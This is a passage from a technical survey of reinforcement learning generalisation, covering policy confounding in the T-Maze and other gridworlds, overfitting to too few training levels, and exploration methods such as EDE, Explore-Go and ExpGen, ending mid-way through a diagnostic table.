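Suau and colleagues trained PPO agents in this maze and tested them in a version where a patch of ice in the middle makes the agent slip between the upper and lower paths. Averaged over 10 runs, the return on the icy maze at first rose with the training return, then fell as the agents committed to their paths, while the training return stayed high. An agent that has slipped onto the other path can no longer tell which goal is correct. Although the ice changes the environment, every path it forces on the agent was also possible in the original maze.

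Suau and colleagues checked that the agents had stopped using the signal by swapping its colour in the network's input, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much the action probabilities moved. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference in the upper right-hand part of the maze, where the agent has to choose a goal. By 100,000 steps it no longer had an effect there and mattered only at the start. The agents had therefore learned the correct rule and then lost it through further training on their own successes.

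### A representation that works under only one policy

Suau and colleagues locate the fault in the agent's state representation, which is the part of the available information that its network actually uses. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the representation of state $s$. It is a Markov representation if it is enough to predict the reward and its own next value:

$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a), \qquad P(\Phi(s') \mid s,a) = P(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

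for every state $s$ and every action $a$. In the T-Maze, the smallest such representation is the signal together with the current location.

A representation is π-Markov if these equations hold for the states that the policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there, whether or not they hold anywhere else. Once the agent settles on its two paths, the location alone is π-Markov from the second step onwards. In the extreme case, a policy that never moves needs no information, because it always sees the same state and gets the same reward.

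The name for the problem, policy confounding, comes from statistics, where a confounder is a factor that influences two others and so makes them correlate. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the next representation. The symbol "do" stands for an intervention. It means setting the variables in $\Phi(s)$ by force and considering every state that fits them, including states that the policy never visits. Under the settled policy, an agent at the green goal always receives 1. If an experimenter puts the agent there, the reward is 1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a π-Markov representation makes do with fewer variables than the smallest Markov one, the policy has confounded it.

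In the T-Maze, a policy based on too little information is optimal, because an agent that forgets the signal still takes a shortest path to the correct goal in every training episode. Its training return is perfect, so the return does not reveal the problem and there is no error for further training to correct. Good policies may be especially prone to this problem because they tend to keep the agent on a few paths.

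Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation and illustrate it with an office robot. The robot has learned to fetch coffee by a direct corridor and to make copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, it goes for coffee through the printer room and returns with copies instead. It had visited that room many times, but never on the way to the coffee machine. A wet floor would test a different kind of generalisation, because the robot has never moved on one.

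A representation that fits the current policy can also make the next policy worse. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the agent reaches state $s_2$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and state $s_3$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Its network treats the two as the same state, which is harmless while the agent almost always takes action $a_1$. Action $a_2$ earns 2 in $s_2$ but $-2/\varepsilon$ in $s_3$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent's first try of $a_2$ has a 90% chance of earning 2, after which the agent may switch to $a_2$ altogether. Its average reward is then $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 20 = -0.2$. An agent that told the two states apart could take $a_2$ only in $s_2$.

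Delgrange and colleagues recommend small updates that keep the new probability of every action within a fixed ratio of the old one. They prove that such updates steadily improve the policy and converge to the best one, provided the agent keeps sampling every state. The proof does not cover a policy that has stopped visiting part of the environment.

### When the shortcut forms

The problem arises in this form only when an agent uses function approximation and its training data covers a narrow set of trajectories. An agent that stores a separate value for every state in a table cannot ignore a variable, but a neural network can, and networks make large problems manageable.

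Suau and colleagues tested the effect of the data with two more gridworlds. In Key2Door, the agent picks up a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the far end. It always has the key by the time it is far along the corridor, so it can rely on its location and forget whether it collected the key. The test starts the agent near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent walks along the top row of a grid to a goal, and its observation includes one bit for the row. That bit never changes on the best path, so the agent can ignore it until a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. Diversion requires no memory, so the problem also affects agents that don't have to remember anything.

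PPO did poorly on all three tests after an initial improvement. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from data its current policy has just collected. DQN is off-policy and learns from a buffer of older experience, which can include the agent's early exploration. With a buffer of 100,000 steps, DQN did as well in the test versions as in training, but with 10,000 steps its performance on the icy maze declined because newer data, mostly repetitions of the final paths, had replaced the early data.

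Randomness helped in some of the mazes. DQN with the small buffer coped with the ice if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time, and PPO coped if the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. The same measures worked in Diversion but not in Key2Door. Randomness can break a correlation only if it produces cases in which the correlation fails. That probably didn't happen in Key2Door, because an agent that starts beside the key and makes occasional random moves will still almost never reach the door without it.

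These are toy environments designed to bring out the effect, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common it is in realistic ones.

### Timers, postures and memorised moves

Several earlier experiments in larger environments found agents relying on features of their own routine, the simplest being a memorised sequence of moves. Atari games are deterministic, so the same buttons pressed at the same moments produce the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) tested an algorithm called the Brute, which searches for a high-scoring sequence of actions without using the screen to choose them. In the game Asterix it scored 6,909, about twice DQN's 3,501. When the researchers made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time, the Brute's score fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. In Space Invaders the same change cut the Brute's score from 1,432 to 148 and hardly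 affected DQN's.

An agent can also rely on a clock instead of a memorised sequence. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with a reward for moving forward. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the on-screen timer, and an agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the mean reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. These gains are larger than the variation between runs but still modest, so the timer was probably only one of several misleading cues. The maps also highlighted drifting clouds in the background.

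Suau and colleagues reduce the Sonic case to a gridworld with a fixed starting point and a visible clock. If the agent always walks the same route, the time alone determines where it is and what it should do next. The agent therefore relies on the clock, which is irrelevant to the task, whereas in the T-Maze it ignores a variable that the task requires.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, found that agents trained to control simulated robots can fail far more often from states reached by other agents than from their own. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of four algorithms and four robots, and had each agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. On Humanoid, a two-legged robot that has to run without falling, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of cases when they continued from their own states and in 81.6% when they continued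 from the states of other PPO agents. For SAC, the algorithm with an entropy bonus built into its reward, the figures were 0.9% and 38.0%. The states were recoverable, since the agents that reached them continued with few failures.

Videos of the SAC agents suggested why. Each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a fixed posture that differed from agent to agent. An agent that took over from another had to change to its own posture without falling. Ant, a four-legged robot, is much harder to tip over, and most agents failed on fewer than 5% of the states they took over from other agents.

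Suau and colleagues count these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. The evidence is less specific than in the T-Maze, because nobody identified a cue that the running agents wrongly relied on. Different agents visited states that barely overlapped, so the agents could also have failed because they had never practised recovering from unfamiliar postures.

Practice from unfamiliar states helped. Lan and colleagues let SAC agents begin some training episodes from the states of other agents. With 16 such partners, the failure rate on the states of other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 13.2%, but with only one partner it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent overfitted to that partner. Another method needed less computation and used no partners. It restarted the agent from states it had visited earlier in training, favouring those with the lowest current value estimates. This cut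 the failure rate to 5.8%, with no loss of return in the ordinary test. An agent's training history was more varied than its final behaviour, which is also why a large replay buffer protects DQN.

In all these cases the agent's behaviour creates or strengthens the misleading correlation, but designers can also build one into the tasks by accident. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to answer factual questions with web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual questions also carried a formatting cue. When the researchers added that cue to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. Trying more actions in training would not have removed this correlation, because no mathematical question in training carried the cue.

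### The advantage function as a partial remedy

A standard part of policy-gradient training may already offer some protection. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studied the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under the policy. Most policy-gradient algorithms use advantages instead of raw $Q$-values because this makes the updates less noisy.

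Suau shows that they also change the relative weight of common and rare experiences. If the value estimate $V$ sees only the representation $\Phi(s)$, then

$$A^{\pi}_{\Phi}(s,a) = \big(1 - P^{\pi}(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \tilde Q\big)$$

where $P^{\pi}(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the share of this state and action among all those that look the same to the agent, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the others. The more routine the combination, the closer the first factor is to zero.

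The table gives a numerical example of the effect, using a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent in the table ignores this and uses only its location. When it is one step from the door, moving right has a $Q$-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it.

| Probability of the best action | Chance of having the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
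|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With raw $Q$-values, each move to the right with the key has a weight of 1 and pushes the policy towards moving right at this location. A move to the right without the key has a weight of 0, so it doesn't correct the policy. With advantages, routine successes have almost no weight once the policy is good, while the rare mistake has a large negative weight.

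The exact gradient is the same in both cases. The difference comes from training on small samples, in which the agent may have the key every time. A large weight on a rare case cannot help if the case never appears in the sample, and in the last row it occurs at most about once in a thousand visits. Much of the protection therefore probably comes from the tiny weight on routine successes, which leaves earlier learning about the key intact.

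Suau trained PPO and REINFORCE on the same three gridworlds, with 10 runs per setting. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while those trained on $Q$-values did poorly in the test versions. When Suau repeated the input-swapping check in the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages used the signal throughout the maze. They also kept taking various shortest paths instead of settling on one per colour, so their better test results may come partly from more varied data as well as from the reweighting.

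PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the original experiments. Suau attributes this to the way most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. A batch of routine successes with advantages near 0.006 then gets weights as large as those in any other batch. In Key2Door, PPO did badly on the test with this rescaling and well without it. Larger batches also helped agents trained on $Q$-values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the T-Maze.

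Suau does not claim that the remedy works in complex environments or guarantees a representation based on real causes. The theorem also assumes that the $Q$-values come at least partly from actual returns. A network that estimated them from the same incomplete representation would miss the same information.

### Too few levels

A better-known kind of overfitting comes from training in too few environments. An agent may explore each one thoroughly and still fail in new environments, because it has not seen enough of them to learn what they have in common.

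Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with randomly generated mazes. The agent gained 1 point for each of two objects, lost 1 for each of two others, and gained 0.1 for taking a key, which ended the episode, so the maximum was 2.1. It also lost 1 point if it did not finish within 200 steps. The table shows average rewards in the simplest type of maze for the three agents with the highest training reward out of 20 in each setting. The two network types are a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole map, and a fully connected one, which does not.

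| Training levels | Training reward (both networks) | Test reward, convolutional | Test reward, fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The training reward was perfect in every row, so it could not be used to predict the test reward. To see how much the agents could memorise, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues also randomly made the reward for each object in each training maze positive or negative, so that nothing the agents learned could help in a new maze. With 1,000 such mazes, the convolutional agents still reached a training reward of 2.0, but their test reward was −0.1.

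Making the game sometimes repeat an agent's previous action did not expose memorisation. Agents that had memorised ten levels still scored highly on them, although the same change had made the Brute perform badly. A network can correct a small deviation from a memorised route. Changing the starting point sometimes exposed the memorisation. In one tunnel-shaped maze from its own training set, an agent trained on ten levels collected nothing when it started from a different place. The agent lacked experience both of other mazes and of other parts of this one, so the two shortages can occur together.

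Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues noted that too little exploration can resemble either overfitting or underfitting. But their experiments varied the number and type of levels, so they did not test whether more exploration would have changed the outcome.

Later work showed that the number of levels needed varies widely from task to task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the random seeds that set the starting conditions. About ten training seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that the agent has to swing up, and five for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. When they added four more boxes and specified which one to aim for, a gap between training and test performance remained even with 100 seeds. Later in 2018, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* reported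 a sizeable gap after training on 20,000 mazes where the agent saw only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. The games in Procgen needed up to 10,000 levels, which is within this range.

The network's architecture also affects overfitting, and the number of parameters alone does not predict how. Song and colleagues trained controllers for a linear system whose inputs included 100 useful numbers and 1,000 that were specific to each training level. Adding irrelevant inputs widened the generalisation gap, but adding linear layers narrowed it, even though such layers do not let the controller represent anything new. In the maze experiments, larger convolutional networks memorised random rewards better than smaller ones, yet still generalised better than fully connected networks when the rewards were regular.

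With a suitable representation, standard algorithms can learn rules that apply far beyond the training levels. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2025) learned policies for whole families of planning problems using graph neural networks, which operate on objects and the relations between them. They attribute the remaining failures mainly to known limits on what such networks can express and to domains where no policy can be both general and optimal.

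## Does more exploration in training help in new environments?

If agents overfit because they practise in too narrow a range of situations, exploring more in training should help them in new environments. It clearly does in small test environments, but on larger benchmarks the effect varies from game to game and depends on how the agent explores and what it learns from the extra experience.

### A grid with two starting points

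Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used a grid of 5 × 5 cells. In training, the agent always starts in the same corner, and the goal is four moves away along the edge. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and every other move gives −0.04. In the test, the goal stays in the same place, but the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away.

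The best possible return is 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test, but a policy with one wrong action can end with a return of −10. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so one wrong action can keep it in the same cell until the episode ends after 250 steps.

The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the reward it brings and the estimated value of the next state. Some explored with the ε-greedy rule, while others used a version of UCB that counts how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Over 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both kinds quickly learned the best route in training. In the test, the UCB agents reliably found it, while the ε-greedy agents failed more often and their results varied widely between runs, even with ε at 0.9, the best of the ten values that Jiang and colleagues tried.

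These agents had no neural network. Each stored its estimates in a table with a separate entry for every action in every state, so it could not have learned a misleading representation or applied what it learned in one cell to a similar cell. The ε-greedy agents failed because their entries for the distant cells were wrong. Every training episode began in the same corner and ended at the goal, so an agent that explored at random spent much less time in the far part of the grid.

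In Q-learning, the number of steps needed to estimate every value accurately is known to be roughly inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair. The grid has about 100 pairs, so exploring evenly would give each pair about 1% of the steps. If the rarest pair gets only 0.01%, the agent needs about 100 times as many steps as it would if it explored evenly. The values along the training route become accurate long before that, which is why the training return looks perfect.

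Poor exploration was probably not the only reason ε-greedy Q-learning did worse in the test. Q-learning passes information about the goal back one step per update, so the information reaches a distant cell only after repeated visits to the cells in between. Jiang and colleagues also tried two methods that update from whole episodes. Both did better in the test than ε-greedy Q-learning despite exploring in simple ways, but neither did as well as UCB.

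They show how the same thing could happen in a video game, using a simplified version of Procgen's Bigfish in which the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. Suppose the nearest small fish in the training level is above the player. The agent learns to swim up, and its experience fits "swim up" just as well as "avoid the big fish". In a new level, a big fish is above the player. An agent that had also tried a longer route in training, down and to the right, would recognise its position after one move in the new level and know how to continue.

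### Seeking only the uncertainty that data can remove

For larger problems, Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which steers the agent towards actions whose values are uncertain, but only if more data would reduce the uncertainty.

This distinction matters when an agent trains on many levels. Two levels can show the same screen but lead to very different rewards. The agent can't tell which level it is in, so the screen's value stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. An exploration bonus for unpredictable values would keep attracting the agent to such screens, much as television static attracts an agent that seeks prediction errors.

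EDE builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that estimates a whole distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. It describes the distribution by $N$ quantiles, which run from a typical bad outcome to a typical good one. EDE trains $M$ copies of the network's output layers, known as heads, on different samples of the data. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, $\bar\theta_j$ the average of that quantile over all heads, and $Q$ the average over all quantiles. Then

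$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\big(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\big)^2, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{ale}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\big(\bar\theta_j - Q\big)^2$$

The first quantity, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the heads' estimates differ. The second, aleatoric uncertainty, measures the spread of returns that remains after averaging over the heads. The agent chooses the action with the highest $Q + \varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}$, where $\varphi$ sets how much it explores.

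For example, suppose an agent has two heads with two quantiles each. At a fork in a maze, the treasure is on the left in half of the levels, and both heads predict a return of 0 for one quantile and 10 for the other if the agent goes left. The epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 25. In an unfamiliar corridor, one head predicts 2 for both quantiles and the other predicts 8, so the epistemic uncertainty is 9 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0. An agent that adds the two uncertainties goes back to the fork, where it has nothing left to learn, while EDE goes to the corridor because it uses only the epistemic uncertainty.

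EDE also keeps exploring after it has found a good policy, because a network can lose what it learned about states that no longer appear in its training data. Several copies of the agent collect data in parallel, each with a different value of $\varphi$, so some always explore more than others.

On Procgen, after the usual 25 million training steps on 200 levels, EDE's median test score was almost three times QR-DQN's. Two other methods, Bootstrapped DQN and DQN with a UCB bonus, explore according to total uncertainty. Both scored below plain DQN, although they do well on Atari, where the agent trains and tests on the same game. EDE also did much worse when Jiang and colleagues gave it a bonus for total uncertainty.

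On Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7% after a million steps. Rainbow, the DQN variant that this version of EDE builds on, scored 4.3%, and PPO scored 4.6%. Every episode of Crafter takes place in a newly generated world, so the agent has no fixed set of levels to overfit. The result shows that better exploration helped the agent learn across many worlds, but it doesn't measure a generalisation gap.

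The Procgen scores for individual games show a similar pattern, with much of the improvement coming from better training:

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | EDE, training | EDE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Starpilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Chaser | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

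In Bigfish, EDE's test score was six times PPO's, but the gap between training and test scores was almost the same (5.4 against 5.5). In supervised learning terms, EDE's gain came mostly from less underfitting. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks in a maze, EDE did about as well as PPO in training and slightly worse on new levels. In Chaser, it learned little even in training. PPO and EDE differ in more than how they explore, so the table can't isolate the effect of exploration. With five heads, EDE also runs about 2.4 times slower than QR-DQN.

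### Test situations the agent could not have reached

One objection to the grid result is that every test cell is also in the training environment, so an agent that has memorised the right move in every cell will pass the test. *Explore-Go* (2024) raises this point about its own subject and concedes that "generalisation" may not be the best word for such a case. It divides test states into reachable ones, which some sequence of actions in the training environments could lead to, and unreachable ones, which no sequence could.

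Exploration can help with test states that are reachable during training, because the agent can practise them in advance if it gets to them. It is less obvious why exploration should help with unreachable states, such as those with a new maze layout or background colour, which no action in a training level can produce. Even perfect play in every reachable state does not guarantee good play in unreachable ones.

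*Explore-Go* gives a small example in which an agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid. In each of the four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour. Extra moves let the agent jump from the end of one arm to the end of the next.

An agent that has learned the best routes always walks straight to the centre. If the background is blue whenever the agent starts at the top, then "go down when the background is blue" works every time, as does the intended rule, "go towards the centre". Because the agent always takes the best route, it sees only four of the 16 possible combinations of arm and colour, and none in which the two rules differ, as in policy confounding.

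If the agent also jumps between arms, it will sometimes be on the left arm with a blue background, where it should go right, and at the top with a red one, where it should still go down. Colour no longer predicts the correct action, so training favours ignoring it. The agent is then more likely to act correctly when it meets a colour it has never seen.

Researchers in supervised learning get a similar effect with data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training examples, such as recoloured photographs, with the same labels. An exploring agent collects similar variations by moving around. But augmentation removes only the correlations that the altered copies break, so a network could still fit all 16 combinations and respond badly to a new colour.

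### Starting each episode somewhere else

*Explore-Go* begins each training episode with a phase in which the agent ignores the reward and only explores, for a random number of steps up to a limit $K$. The agent then starts an ordinary episode from wherever it ended up, and learns only from that episode. This changes where episodes start but not how the policy collects its training data, so the method also works with on-policy algorithms such as PPO, whereas EDE depends on a store of older data.

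On the cross-shaped grid, Explore-Go explored with random moves for up to eight steps. Over 100 runs, it learned more slowly than plain PPO but reached a similar training return and did much better on new background colours. On Procgen, the exploration phase lasted up to 200 steps and used a second agent trained on random network distillation bonuses. Over five runs, Explore-Go's test score was about the same as PPO's in 11 of the 16 games. It looked better in three (Bigfish, Plunder and Starpilot) and slightly worse in two (Chaser and Ninja).

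In the three games that improved, other objects move by themselves, so an agent can reach different situations without going far. This suggests that the exploring agent was not good at getting around, and that the method had little chance to help in the other games. The exploration phase also uses up steps. With a limit of 200, the main agent learns nothing from up to 100 steps per episode on average. In many games, Explore-Go either changed nothing or slowed training.

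Several studies have found that exploration bonuses designed for a single environment can work badly when the levels vary. One likely reason is that a bonus based on all of training fades for features common to many levels, such as corridors, even though the agent still has to search the corridors of its current level. Many methods for varied levels therefore add a count that restarts in every episode. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that most exploration research has aimed at high scores in hard games such as Montezuma's Revenge, rather than at good scores across a whole benchmark.

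### Are the extra lessons correct?

The same research group (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) returned to the question in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* with different tests, mainly in Four Rooms. In this environment, the agent has to find its way to a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, and the starting point, goal and doorway positions vary. The agents trained on 200 arrangements and were tested on 200 unreachable ones, meaning that their combination of goal and doorways did not occur in training.

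In one experiment, adding random moves to a DQN agent's training data hardly changed its training return and slightly raised its test return, in line with the augmentation argument. But the agent's value estimates, averaged over all states in the training environments, became less accurate.

The reason is the way Q-learning produces its own labels. The training target for action $a$ in state $s$ is

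$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If a random move takes the agent somewhere it rarely goes, $Q(s',a')$ is little more than a guess. Suppose the true value of $s'$ is 0.9 and the network's estimate is 0.2. The agent then learns that a perfectly good move is bad. It is as if someone had enlarged a set of photographs and labelled some of the new ones wrongly. The extra data breaks some misleading correlations, but to fit the wrong labels the network may pick up new ones.

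Explore-Go largely avoids this problem because, after exploring, it acts normally from the new starting point and sees what its actions lead to. Weltevrede and colleagues compared it with the part of EDE that keeps some copies of the agent exploring throughout training. Continuous exploration reached a larger share of the possible states and actions than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were less accurate and its test return was lower. Raising the exploration bonus of an ordinary DQN agent from 0.01 to 0.5 also gave more varied data and a lower test return than Explore-Go. Each result is the average of 20 runs.

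In Four Rooms, the agent that explored most did not generalise best, whereas Jiang and colleagues had suggested that extra exploration might not always help but should not hurt. The comparison used only one component of EDE, with a count-based bonus, so it does not show that Explore-Go would beat the full method. Weltevrede and colleagues also say that they have not fully isolated the trade-off between coverage and accurate values.

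Explore-Go improved test returns with PPO as well, despite a lower training return, and with SAC on simulated control tasks. It also helped in a version of the first-person game ViZDoom, where the agent sees only what is in front of it. The step counts include the exploration phase, so Explore-Go achieved these gains with fewer training examples than the baselines. Most of the tasks involve reaching a goal, which suits a method that varies the starting point.

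*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a PPO agent in Four Rooms, then trains a group of new networks to copy its choices, a procedure known as distillation. When the data for copying came from Explore-Go's more varied starting points, the group did much better than the original agent in new arrangements. Collecting that data added only about 12% to the original training steps. The extra exploration can therefore come after the agent has learned a competent policy.

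### Exploring during the test

An agent can also explore in the new environment itself. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea for games such as Procgen's Maze, where the right route depends on each level's layout.

Before building their method, they trained agents only to explore. The agent received a reward for reaching screens unlike those it had already seen in the same episode, and nothing for reaching the goal. It learned to tour the whole maze and even to avoid the goal, since reaching it would end the episode. After training on 200 levels, these agents explored new levels nearly as well as familiar ones:

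| Game | Gap when trained to explore | Gap when trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The two columns measure different rewards, so they are not strictly comparable, and a small gap alone could mean that the agents explored badly everywhere. In Maze, though, their performance was close to that of wall-following, a standard strategy for searching mazes. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that the agent can memorise a route to a goal but cannot memorise the goal's location from a tour of the whole maze, because the tour is the same wherever the goal is.

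Their method, ExpGen, combines one exploring agent with ten agents trained on the game's reward. At each step of a new level, the ten vote. If enough of them choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise, it explores for a random number of steps to try to reach a place where they agree again. The random length keeps it from walking back and forth between a place where the ten agree and one where they do not.

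| Game | PPO, training | PPO, test | ExpGen, training | ExpGen, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.6 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Jumper | 8.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Leaper | 5.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Plunder | 9.4 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

ExpGen's score of 8.3 in Maze means that its agent solved 83% of new levels, against 66% for the previous best method, LEEP. LEEP also used a group of agents, but it acted more or less at random when they disagreed. In Maze the gap between training and test scores shrank from 3.5 to 1.3, so ExpGen mostly reduced overfitting, unlike EDE in Bigfish. In many other games ExpGen helped little or not at all, and methods that make the agent insensitive to colours and backgrounds did better. ExpGen combined with one of those methods had the best overall results on Procgen at the time.

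Zisselman and colleagues trained a single agent on a weighted sum of the exploration reward and the game's reward. Its test score in Maze was higher than PPO's for some settings but stayed below ExpGen's.

An agent can also explore less deliberately during the test by keeping its policy's randomness. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested the same PPO agents on new levels, both sampling actions from the policy and always taking the most probable one. In Miner, the average score was 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 without it, while random play scored 1.17. In Fruitbot, sampling lowered the score from 25.79 to 22.89. Keshari suggests that an agent without randomness may repeat the same failing moves in a maze-like game, although he did not isolate the cause. In Heist, even the sampled policy did no better than random play, which makes ExpGen's gain there more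 impressive.

Exploring during the test is harder to justify outside a game. A robot that tries an unfamiliar movement near a person, or a controller that tests an unusual setting in a power station, can do damage that later success would not make up for. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding a second group of networks that would have to agree that an action is not harmful before the agent takes it, but they did not build this.

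### Learning from people who had to explore

If exploratory behaviour is harder to memorise than a direct route, it should also be a better example to imitate. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti et al., 2025) tested this with imitation learning. People played Maze and Heist on 200 levels. Some saw the whole level and took the shortest way to the goal. Others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to search, averaging 51.6 steps per maze compared with 28.6 for the first group. Networks were then trained to copy one group or the other, and every network saw the whole level.

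Both kinds of network did nearly perfectly on the training levels. On new levels, the networks that copied the searching players kept improving with further training, while those that copied the direct players got slightly worse. The searching players' longer games also contained more data, so Zisselman and colleagues gave one set of networks enough extra games by direct players to match the number of steps, but those networks still overfitted.

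They also proved a bound on how far the copied policy falls short in new tasks. One of its terms is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{I}{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated and $I$ measures how much the demonstrator's behaviour depends on knowing which task it is. Cutting $I$ to a quarter shrinks this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The bound assumes, among other things, that the demonstrator always acts the same way given the same history. Another term grows if the demonstrator's choices are poor, so hiding too much information can do more harm than good.

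An experiment with a real robot arm shows both effects. People guided the arm to insert square and star-shaped pegs into matching holes, while random noise of varying strength obscured the camera images they worked from. In one version, a mask hid the shape of the hole instead. The robot then tried two shapes that were not in its training data:

| What the demonstrators saw | Their success rate | Robot, plus-shaped peg | Robot, elliptical peg |
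|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 100% | 20% | 17% |
| Weak noise (up to 100) | 96% | 96% | 79% |
| Medium noise (up to 170) | 95% | 58% | 62% |
| Strong noise (up to 200) | 58% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Demonstrators who saw clear images put the peg straight in, so the robot had no example of how to feel for an unfamiliar hole. Those who saw very noisy images often failed, and so did the robot. Too much exploration probably did not cause these failures, because the demonstrators who worked with the mask visited the most varied states, and the robot did best after copying them. The mask hid only the shape of the hole, so they could still insert the peg every time, whereas the noise affected the whole image.

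### Generalising with less exploration

Exploration is one way to stop an agent from relying on the wrong features. A designer who knows more about how the environments differ can sometimes prevent this directly. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the rewards and the effects of actions change smoothly with some measurable property, such as the weight of a robot's load. From data collected with one load, the method estimates what would have happened with a slightly heavier or lighter one, and the agent also trains on these estimates. This improved results on control tasks of this kind. It would not help with a new maze, because mazes don't vary smoothly.

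A compact representation can also help an agent generalize to new environments. In an example from *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent starts at one of two places and immediately sees a sign that tells it to go left or right. In the test it starts at one of two other places, farther from the goal, and none of the test states is reachable in training. An agent whose decisions depend on everything it has seen soon falls back to random choices, because it has never experienced such long histories. An agent that keeps only the relevant information, the direction on the sign, solves the test perfectly.

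This agent needed no practice in the test states, but its training had to include both signs. If it had started only at places with a sign pointing right, it would not have learned what to do when the sign points left.

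## How can one tell an exploration failure from other causes?

A low score alone is not enough to identify an exploration failure. Two agents playing Atari games can both stop improving halfway through training, one because it never tries an action it now needs, and the other because its neural network has become worse at learning. More exploration would help only the first.

Researchers can narrow down the cause by looking at more than the training and test returns, and by changing one thing in a copy of the agent to see whether the copy starts to improve. The table gives the typical pattern for five causes. In the table, the best return sampled is the average return over the best few percent of training episodes.

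| Cause | Training return | Test return | Best return sampled | Policy entropy | Experiment that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
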